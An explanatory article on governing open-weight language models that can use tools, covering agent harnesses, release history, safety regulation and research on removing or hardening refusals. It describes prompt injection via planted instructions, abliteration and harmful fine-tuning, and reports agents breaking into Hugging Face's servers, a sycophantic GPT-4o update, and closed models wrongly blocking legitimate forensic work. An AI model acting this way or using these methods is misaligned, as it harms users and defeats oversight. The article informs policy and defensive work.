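# Governance of open-weight language models with tool and network access

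## What changes when a downloadable model can use tools

A large language model is a program that takes in text and generates more text. Its weights, billions of numbers set during training, determine its behaviour. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, so anyone with suitable hardware can run, copy or change it. "Open source" usually means that the developer also releases the training code and some account of the data, but many open-weight models come with neither. A closed model stays on the machines of its developer or a licensed host, and users reach it over the internet. Anthropic's Claude models are closed, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI has open weights, and OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind offer both kinds. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor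 at New York University, compared a closed model to a helper whose every dealing with a customer is controlled by the company, and an open-weight model to one that "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with".

For several years, the argument about open weights concerned what a stranger might write or learn with a downloaded model, and how much that added to what other sources already offered (the release's marginal risk). Tools extend the argument to what the model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that uses tools and interacts with its environment, for example by creating files or taking actions on the web, to pursue goals with little or no human oversight. A mistake or a malicious request can therefore lead an agent to delete a folder or send an email. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*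 (2026) estimates that advanced open models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months, so the abilities of today's closed agents are a fair guide to what the public will soon be able to download.

### The agent loop

*Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary software that assembles the prompt (the text the model receives), reads the output, calls tools, keeps track of what has happened and starts the next round without waiting for a person. The model on its own can only return text, so it cannot open a file or run a command.

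*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), documents the harness inside Codex, the company's coding agent. When a programmer asks such an agent to fix a failing software test, the work runs as follows.

1. The programmer, or the programmer's employer, configures the harness. This step grants most of the permissions: which tools the agent may call, which folders it may write to, whether its commands may reach the network, and when the harness must stop and ask a person before it runs a command.
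2. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the goal ("fix the failing test"), a list of the tools, a description of the limits and the name of the current folder. This grants nothing new.
3. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool, in this case a request to run the tests. So far the request is only text, and nothing has happened on the computer.
4. The harness runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to confine its effects, or first puts it to the programmer for approval. An approval here is a permission for one action.
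5. The harness adds the command's output, say an error message that points to a line in a date function, to the prompt and queries the model again.

The model's next requests might be to open the file, change the line and run the tests again. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* gives a similar sequence for fixing a bug in a program's login code. The loop ends when the model returns a message that contains no tool request. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user, and that the harness condenses the history when it grows too long for the model to process. A person who approved the goal at the start may have looked at very few of the actions.

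The sandbox in Codex covers only the built-in shell tool, which runs commands on the computer. Services the user connects through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for attaching outside tools, have to enforce their own limits. So an agent with a tightly confined shell and a connected mail account can still send mail. The user granted that permission by connecting the account, perhaps months earlier and for some other purpose.

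The harness doesn't depend on a particular model either. Codex sends its prompts to a configurable address, and any server with the same interface will work, which is why InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) calls the program model-agnostic. OpenAI built its own open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, to fit that interface. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company trained them to browse the web, run Python code and call developer-defined functions, and it published basic harnesses for them. Replacing a closed model with an open one can therefore require only a change to a settings file. The folder limits, network setting and approvals stay in place, but any protections that ran on the closed model's server are lost.

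Assessing a model is not enough to establish whether a system that contains it is safe. OpenAI published a "model card" for gpt-oss instead of its usual "system card" because other people would build and maintain the systems around the weights. EHO Musings' *Open vs. Closed Weights* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI reports finding that the propensity to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt (the standing instructions at the head of a conversation). This is a company's figure about its own product, quoted second-hand without the method behind it, and "can" leaves the typical effect unclear. If it is even roughly right, the same weights behave very differently depending on software and instructions that are not included in the download.

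### From developer to user

Up to seven parties are involved between the training of an open model and an action on somebody's computer. The developer trains the model and decides whether to publish the weights. A modifier changes published weights, often by fine-tuning (further training on new data), and may publish the result. A model hub stores and distributes the originals and the variants; Hugging Face is the best-known. An inference provider runs models on its own machines and sells access to them. A harness maker writes the software that runs the agent loop, which may also be free to download, as Codex's source code is. The deployer combines the model and harness into a working system and chooses the tools and permissions. The user gives the agent its goals.

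One party often fills several of these roles. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, so a programmer with a good laptop can be host, deployer and user at once. A model can also pass through many parties. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, observe that open models more often result from several stages of modification and redistribution, frequently across national borders. Any party along the way can introduce a harmful behaviour, including a backdoor (a hidden response to a particular trigger), and having many parties makes it harder to establish who is responsible for the damage.

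### Who holds the controls

A company that serves its own closed model can ask customers who they are, watch for misuse, filter requests and answers, close accounts and change the model for everyone at once. Casper and colleagues explain that none of these controls works reliably once the weights are public, because users can switch off filters outside the model, alter the model itself and run it where nobody else is watching.

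| Means of control | Closed model | Open model at an inference provider | Self-hosted open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Developer or licensed host | Inference provider | Deployer, for its own users only |
| Monitoring | Developer or licensed host | Inference provider | Deployer, if it chooses to keep records |
| Filters on requests and answers | Developer or licensed host | Inference provider; the deployer can add more | Deployer, who can also switch them off |
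| Suspension | Developer or licensed host can close an account | Inference provider, on its own service only | Deployer, for its own users; nobody can suspend the deployer |
| Updates | Developer, for all users of its service | Inference provider picks the version it serves | Deployer decides whether to install them |
| Recall | Developer can withdraw the model from service | Inference provider can stop serving it; other copies remain | Nobody; existing copies keep working |
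| Tool permissions | Deployer, or the developer where it runs the agent itself | Deployer | Deployer |

Updates and recall matter most when a fault is discovered after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have removed the copies already in use. When OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, it acknowledged that a determined attacker could fine-tune them to get past their refusals, and that the company would be unable to add protections or revoke access.

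People can also use an open model without downloading it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish local hosting, on the user's own hardware, from managed hosting, where another organisation runs the machines. A managed service can monitor requests, limit their rate, require a login and block a customer at any time, whether the model's weights are open or closed. Self-hosting, as they define it, covers rented cloud machines as well as the user's own hardware. Renting requires an account, so the cloud company has a record of the customer even if it never sees a prompt. But a customer whom one provider blocks can try another or download the weights.

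A self-hosting deployer can rebuild much of the protection. OpenAI has published gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that sorts content by risk, and a deployer can place it in front of another model as a filter. This can help a company that wants to keep customers from misusing its service, but it doesn't constrain a deployer who chooses not to use a filter.

### What openness offers

The missing controls are also the reason many people want open models. The most obvious attraction is cost, although it depends on how one runs the model. In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues recorded prices per million output tokens (word fragments) of $1.10 for DeepSeek v3, an open-weight model from China, $15 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-4. Running DeepSeek v3 locally took eight specialised chips costing about $256,000 in total, excluding servers. Local hosting saves money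 over a long period of heavy use, or with a small model, but paying by the token is cheaper for occasional users.

Privacy matters more with agents than with chatbots. In the loop above, everything the harness collects goes back into the prompt, so a closed model's server receives the contents of each file and message the agent reads. With local hosting, none of it has to leave the user's premises. Solaiman and colleagues add that local users can fine-tune the model without restriction for a task or language the developer neglected, and can keep the same version for as long as they like, whereas a hosted model can change without notice.

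Open weights also benefit researchers. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, with making independent safety research possible on a system close to the state of the art. The Singapore Consensus also says that open weights distribute power and reduce single points of failure.

An incident in 2026 shows the value of not depending on a model supplier. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the company's staff tried to reverse-engineer the attack with advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards misclassified this work as an attempted attack and blocked it, CBS News reported, and Hugging Face turned to open-weight models to help with the investigation.

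### Three sources of harm

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) sorts the risks of Operator, a closed agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf, by where the fault lies. The user may ask for something harmful, the model may do something the user did not want, or a website may mislead the agent. Open weights affect each of these risks differently.

A provider's safeguards make the greatest difference when the user intends harm. Operator refused 97% of the tasks in an internal test of harmful requests such as illicit purchases. Its provider also blocked certain websites, used automated and human review, and acted against offenders' accounts. A self-hosted model comes with only the refusals, and further training can weaken those. CBS News found more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", the usual word for a model whose tendency to refuse has been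 removed. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a closed model's safety training through the provider's own fine-tuning service, but adds that doing so is far cheaper, and irreversible, once the weights are public. The larger difference is that the provider of a hosted model can act on misuse it discovers. When Anthropic discovered in 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned and reported the accounts. The developer of a self-hosted model would probably never have known.

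Agents that exceed their instructions are a problem for both open and closed models. OpenAI ran Operator without its protections on 100 everyday tasks, such as purchases and email management, and counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder set for the wrong date. OpenAI then had the agent ask for confirmation before consequential steps, which it estimated cut the risk by about 90%. Such failures have little to do with who can download the weights, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a developer of closed models. Openness does change the remedy, because the developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw a faulty version from the people who run it, and a confirmation step outside the model exists only if the harness maker or the deployer adds one.

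The remaining danger comes from outsiders. In a prompt injection, an agent reads text that somebody has planted in a web page, email or file and follows it as though it were an instruction. This is possible because the loop puts the user's goal and the tools' output in the same prompt. A programmer's agent that opens a file to repair a test may find a comment instructing it to send the project's passwords to a stranger. If the agent can read the passwords and has network access, the stranger can get them without breaking into the programmer's computer.

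Closed agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection. OpenAI tested Operator on 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions. The agent was susceptible in 62% of them with no protection, 47% with warnings in its instructions, and 23% after all the changes to the model. Because OpenAI chose known failures, the percentages are a poor guide to how often ordinary users would encounter the problem, but they show that training reduced it without eliminating it. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly found that success rates for prompt injection were falling across the field, but that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

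Open weights make prompt injection somewhat worse, though a careful deployer can partly offset this. For a later version of Operator, OpenAI listed a separate monitor that examines the current screen and pauses the agent if it detects something suspicious. Whoever hosts an open model has to supply an equivalent. Attackers can also download the same weights and practice attacks on them in private. The model itself may also be less resistant to injection. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to give priority to instructions from the system, then the developer, then the user, and last to text from tools. In tests where a user's message conflicted with a higher-ranking one, both models generally did worse than o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar ability, and the company could not explain why. Deployers can fine-tune either model against the attacks they encounter. They can also keep passwords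 out of the agent's reach, which works with any model.

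## 2019 to 2024: release decisions about models that produced text

### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights), trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. It could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent text, though a good result often took a few tries. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated production of spam, phishing emails and abusive posts.

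OpenAI therefore published only a much smaller version and the code for generating text with it, and withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. The company knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

In May the company turned this delay into a schedule, which it called staged release. It would release progressively larger versions, and people would study the effects of each before the next came out. The first version had 124 million parameters. One with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Four research organisations examined the full model before the public could download it.

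Research on GPT-2's risks produced mixed results. In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had selected the GPT-2 articles, to imitate how a disinformation operation would work. In a later survey, readers rated the full model's credibility 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million-parameter version's 6.72, and OpenAI cited the small difference as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but it had estimated that a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy.

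By November 2019, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code for doing so and no actual cases. This is weak evidence of safety, because OpenAI could not monitor people who ran the smaller versions themselves, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 suggests that how long a developer can hold a model back depends on other developers' restraint. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model five times as large. None of them had published a model of GPT-2's full size, and Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI had adopted staged releases of their own. By November, some other developers had released larger models.

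Staged release also requires the developer to keep the weights secret between stages. In 2022 Stability AI offered a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to publish the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### The Llama leak

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and tried to control who received the weights. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), researchers at universities, companies, governments and civil-society groups could apply for access, and Meta would decide case by case. The licence prohibited commercial use.

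A week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server. Meta had Hugging Face take down the copies on its site, but Meta could do little about the rest. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, argued that Meta had the worst of both arrangements, because the model was still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it.

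In June 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the leak. They feared the model would be used for spam, fraud, malware and harassment. In their example, ChatGPT refused to write a note from a supposed son asking for money to get out of trouble, but LLaMA wrote it. ChatGPT was a finished product, while Meta had trained LLaMA only to continue text, so the example mostly shows that LLaMA lacked refusals, which Meta could no longer add to the leaked copies. The senators could document only minor misuse of LLaMA. People had automated their conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford researchers had withdrawn a chatbot built on the model after it gave false and troubling answers.

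The senators also accepted that open models could help researchers find and fix faults and could keep a few companies from dominating the field. Meta moved further toward openness in July 2023, when it published Llama 2 for anyone to download under a licence that allowed most commercial uses.

### Measuring the added risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that much of the disagreement over such releases came from people analysing different parts of the problem. They proposed a fixed order of steps for assessing marginal risk, the risk an open release adds compared with closed models and older technology such as web search.

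1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here, a fraudster uses a downloaded model to write emails tailored to each recipient.
2. Establish the existing risk. Fraudsters already write such emails themselves, and some use closed chatbots.
3. List the existing defences. Mail services and operating systems filter out suspicious messages whether a person or a model wrote them.
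4. Look for evidence of added risk. An analyst would have to show that fraudsters with open models deceive more people than they otherwise would, after the filters have done their work. Fluent text alone doesn't establish this.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to whatever risk remains. They can improve the filters, possibly with the help of the same open models.

The analyst must then state the assumptions behind the result, for example about how quickly models will improve or become cheaper to run. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against this list and found six incomplete. A 2023 study of phishing, for instance, covered neither the existing defences nor the evidence of added risk. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete study may still be correct, but it cannot establish on its own that open models make society less safe.

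Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to sexualised images of real people and found that open models added considerable risk. Users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person and run them on an ordinary phone or laptop, and the models had already caused documented harm. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the added risk low. Attackers had used automated tools for years, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which a malicious user had succeeded with an open model.

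They also warned against treating all cyber threats as a single threat. If the fraudster gives a downloaded model a shell and a network connection and instructs it to break into a company, the first step changes because the fraudster no longer has to know how to do the work. The agent can examine a server, try a way in, read the error message and try again.

The existing risk includes skilled intruders and free programs such as Metasploit, which both security testers and attackers use. But a shortage of skilled people limits the number of intrusions, so an analyst has to measure how much expert labour the agent replaces. A search engine does none of that labour, although it can supply the same information as the agent. Software updates, access controls and layered protections still help when the agent attacks a server directly, but mail filters do not.

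The evidence step changes most for agents. Researchers can test phishing text by asking people whether they believe it. To test an intrusion agent, they have to run it against a realistic network, record how far it gets, and compare that with what the same person achieves using older tools or a closed agent. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that closed models are an imperfect baseline, because a provider has trouble distinguishing a defender's search for flaws from an attacker's. Still, a provider that hosts an agent during a long intrusion sees many commands and can close the account before the intrusion is finished. The loss of monitoring therefore probably matters more for an intrusion than for a single email.

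Capable open-weight agents make defence harder to predict. Kapoor and colleagues expected automated searches for flaws to benefit defenders, who have better access to their own systems. They stated three assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Capable open-weight agents put the first assumption in doubt, because attackers and defenders can download them on the same day. A company that takes months to install updates also gains little from learning about its flaws sooner.

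Two limits of the method matter for agents. It covers only deliberate misuse, so it leaves out damage that an agent does while carrying out a harmless request. It also cannot alone determine whether to release a model, because it provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits.

### The NTIA report

The US government adopted similar reasoning a few months later. In an executive order of October 2023, President Biden had directed the Department of Commerce to consult the public, report to him on the risks and benefits of powerful models with widely available weights, and recommend policy. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the department's agency for telecommunications and internet policy, received 332 comments and published its findings in July 2024.

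NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than with closed models, greater than with other technologies, and greater than with the open models people could already download. The last condition is practical, since regulators cannot recall weights that are already public. It could also allow risk to build up through a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the one before. NTIA anticipated part of this problem and cautioned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another.

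NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concludes that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. The agency's fact sheet advised monitoring the risks without restricting the weights of systems currently available. NTIA considered the added risk of cyberattacks unclear. It thought the largest near-term effect might be on phishing and similar deception, and that hackers might not bother to replace tools that already worked.

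The recommended monitoring had three parts. First, the government would collect evidence by encouraging audits and disclosures (or compelling them where appropriate), supporting research, and keeping a set of risk indicators and thresholds. Second, it would evaluate that evidence with its own experts and benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match the leading closed ones. Third, if the risks grew, it could restrict access to models or take other measures.

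NTIA acknowledged a weakness in its approach. Researchers mostly study models after release, so proof of a danger might arrive when the weights are already public. The time lag between closed and open models offered a way around this, because NTIA expected open models to match the abilities of closed ones "within months or years". A dangerous ability in a closed model could therefore serve as a warning.

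### SB 1047

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers to act before there was proof of harm. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used a very large amount of computation. The bill was aimed at "critical harms", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol and be able to shut it down promptly.

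The final text limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, so publishing weights did not automatically violate it. The duty therefore also offered no protection once an open model had spread.

Open-model developers found the treatment of modified copies harder to accept. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the safety protocol had to address the possibility that someone would modify the model after training, or use it to create another model, in a way that could cause critical harm. Someone who modified a model took over the developer's duties only after spending more than $10 million on fine-tuning with a large amount of computation. Below that level, the copy still counted as a derivative of the original model. Foley & Lardner (2024), another law firm, noted that the July version of the bill also prohibited developers from releasing a model or derivative to the public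 if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the state's Attorney General would enforce the bill.

Meta and other supporters of open models objected that a developer would be responsible for changes it could neither see nor prevent. Stripping a model's refusals costs far less than $10 million, so a cautious legal department might advise against publishing the weights. Small companies and universities would then lose models to build on, even though few would train one expensive enough for the bill to cover. In August, the legislature partly addressed these objections by replacing a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". Developers then had to guess how much care a court would expect from a company that publishes weights knowing others will alter them.

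Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that thresholds based on cost and size could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored where a system was used. California still had not settled who was responsible for modified copies, and legislators elsewhere had to address that question in the laws that have taken effect since August 2025.

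### Assumptions about text, people and time

Most of these decisions relied on the assumptions that a model's output was text, that a person had to act on it, and that closed models were well ahead of open ones. OpenAI considered the part people played in producing text when it decided which size of GPT-2 to release. In the senators' example of fraud, a person still had to send the letter. There were exceptions by 2024. NTIA's definition of a dangerous model included models that could evade human control, and SB 1047 covered some harms by models acting with little supervision. But the two public-safety risks NTIA examined in detail, weapons and cyberattacks, both concerned what people might do with a model.

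By 2026, agents had most weakened the assumptions that a model only produces text and that a person has to act on it. A developer's tests before release may also go out of date, because someone can later write a better harness for the same weights.

The lead of closed models over open ones had also shrunk. The Singapore Consensus estimated it at only several months, and government testers measured it for cyberattacks in the summer of 2026. Under NTIA's plan, that lead was the time available to notice a dangerous ability and decide how to respond. By comparison, OpenAI had spent nine months on the staged release of GPT-2.

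## 2025: open models trained to use tools, and safeguards built into the weights

### From DeepSeek R1 to gpt-oss

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, and cloud companies were offering it to their customers within days. Palo Alto Networks, a security firm, found the model particularly vulnerable to three kinds of jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse). Alex Stamos, then chief information security officer at the security firm SentinelOne, considered the danger from the weights mostly theoretical because R1 could only produce text. Albergotti (2025), in *DeepSeek's hidden security risks foreshadow AI's future*, quotes his prediction that people would one day download a file with "built-in agentic capabilities" to read the screen, listen to the microphone and fetch things from the web. Stamos thought such a file would be "much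 more concerning".

In February 2025 the search company Perplexity launched a web-research tool that appears to have run on R1, but Perplexity had to add the browsing itself. OpenAI's gpt-oss models were already trained to use tools when they were released on 5 August 2025. After the initial training on text, OpenAI taught them to do this through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. The models can call a tool in the middle of their reasoning. According to OpenAI, the larger model came close to o4-mini in coding and tool use, and it fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

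Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K2.5 set the state of the art for searching and browsing as an agent when it was released in January 2026.

### OpenAI fine-tunes its own model for harm

Developers had usually estimated an open model's risk by testing the version they were about to release, for example by counting how often it refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) point out that a determined attacker won't use that version. Before the release of gpt-oss, they therefore fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity.

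They wanted to know whether the resulting model would reach the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. The researchers did not try to reach High in the framework's third category, AI self-improvement, because the model was far from that level and they doubted a little more training would change that.

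Their imaginary attacker had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. The work had two parts. First, Wallace and colleagues rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals to nearly zero while largely preserving its other abilities. Then they trained it in each field with tools:

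- For biology, the model had a web browser. It practised on expert questions and on laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors.
- For cybersecurity, it had a terminal with standard penetration-testing programs, and a browser that blocked sites with published solutions. It practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a program or decodes a message to find a hidden string.

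For comparison they used three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged below High. In biology they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model by jailbreaking it. In cybersecurity they made no comparison with other open models.

| Test of the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b | Against o3 | Against other open models | Against human experts |
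|---|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge of biological threats, multiple choice | 1 point higher | Similar to Kimi K2 | Below the experts' consensus answers (80%) |
| Long-form questions on creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference | Above the baseline (20%) |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 | Below the baseline (54%) |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | Lower | Higher | Below the 80th-percentile expert (36.4%) |
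| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | About 3 points lower | Not compared | Not measured |
| Five cyber ranges, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared | Not measured |

Small gaps in these results mean little because some margins of error were several points wide. On the multiple-choice test, o3 is one point behind in the paper but ahead in the model card, which covers the release version. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests, on which the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

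The released model scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them, so the score was a poor measure of its ability. After the extra training, it did better than the experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the browser.

Neither removing refusals nor giving the model a browser helped in cybersecurity. The original model never refused these exercises. The fine-tuned model did not try the browser in 74% of attempts and found something helpful with it in only 4%. Most of the failures had little to do with security. The model misjudged time limits, made mistakes in its tool requests and abandoned promising approaches too early.

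The model could also have solved more challenges through repeated attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three quarters of them. Someone searching public code for flaws on a private machine might be able to make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

The cybersecurity results were likely to go out of date quickly, because every developer of agents is trying to fix poor time management and clumsy tool use, and these fixes can make a model better at intrusion without any training in it. The models that scored zero on the cyber ranges date from mid-2025, and government testers revisited the question in the summer of 2026.

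The tests also used simple harnesses. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had got better results with harnesses that track progress and delegate work to other agents. Three outside reviewers (SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang) made 22 recommendations about the method. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. It declined another urgent recommendation, to use a stronger harness throughout, because it expected little further gain.

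Such a test can still miss something. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". But OpenAI's test was far more informative than a refusal rate, because it measured what a hostile user could do with the weights.

### A baseline that moves with the market

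OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after fine-tuning. The company also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, since an existing open model already scored about as well on most tests. It published the weights.

Wallace and colleagues say that OpenAI gave this second, relative question more weight than in earlier releases because it could not intervene after release. But the answer depends on what competitors have published. When testing began, OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the testing, and OpenAI cites their results as confirmation that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the field. These capable models from two other companies reduced the risk that gpt-oss added, though gpt-oss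 itself was as dangerous as before.

The next developer can point to gpt-oss in turn. Wallace and colleagues share NTIA's worry that risk could build up in small steps, in this case to High or beyond, and recommend also considering absolute risk. OpenAI's High threshold was a limit on absolute risk, but OpenAI wrote it and it binds only OpenAI.

OpenAI disclosed another weakness in the comparison. It had not fine-tuned the other open models for harm, and it had not given most of them a browser. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, so it doesn't undermine the decision to release. But it also means that the most dangerous model already in circulation was probably more capable than the scores suggest.

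### Why refusals are easy to remove

A model acquires most of its knowledge in its first and longest stage of training, from trillions of words of text. Developers later train it to decline requests on certain subjects, but this leaves most of what it knows about those subjects in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that likens the effect of this later training to a thin "wrapper" around the model's abilities.

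Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards built into them. One way is to train the model a little further on examples in which it complies with requests it would otherwise refuse. Another, abliteration, finds and suppresses the pattern in the model's internal calculations that accompanies a refusal. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to undo even fine-tuning methods designed to resist such tampering.

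A company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents may also weaken the model's refusals by accident, without noticing. An agent's resistance to prompt injection comes from the same late stage of training as its refusals, so it may be equally fragile. A deployer who fine-tunes an agent has reason to test both again.

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, examined how much skill it takes to remove a model's safeguards. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that the Financial Times removed them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using free software and no specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 complied with requests about a chemical attack, card theft and child sexual abuse.

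The creator of the software told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. He said he had removed the safeguards from Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and downloads are not the same as users. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reports that by the end of August 2026 a Californian start-up called Abliteration had launched a commercial version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards. The Chinese company Z.ai had published the original model that month.

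The Financial Times tests measured whether the models were willing to answer, not whether their answers would have worked. Google called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it evaluates its models before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company told the newspaper that it assesses what its open models can do and does not release one that poses a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Both positions assume that refusals will not hold, and rely on the model being unable to do serious harm without them.

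### Training a model to resist changes

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. Tamper-resistant training simulates hostile fine-tuning while the model is being trained and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack fails. Circuit breaking disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material so that the model cannot produce a coherent answer.

Developers of safeguards built into the weights often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. Casper and colleagues found that the best safeguards survive only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Part of the gap arises because developers choose the attacks and settings for their own tests, and an attacker can choose different ones.

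Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tried to remove this advantage by testing 21 open models in the same way. Five were versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened by different methods. Each model faced nine kinds of tampering, and for each pairing of model and tampering, the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings to find the most damaging one. They then scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were.

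Every model, including the five hardened ones, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The researchers counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition, some altered models agreed to every request but were too incompetent to help much. Some of the thousands of altered models online may be in the same state, so their number is a poor measure of the danger.

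Fine-tuning may not be the only weakness. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav used simpler, well-known methods to raise the success rate of attacks on hardened models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. They proposed a new defence in response.

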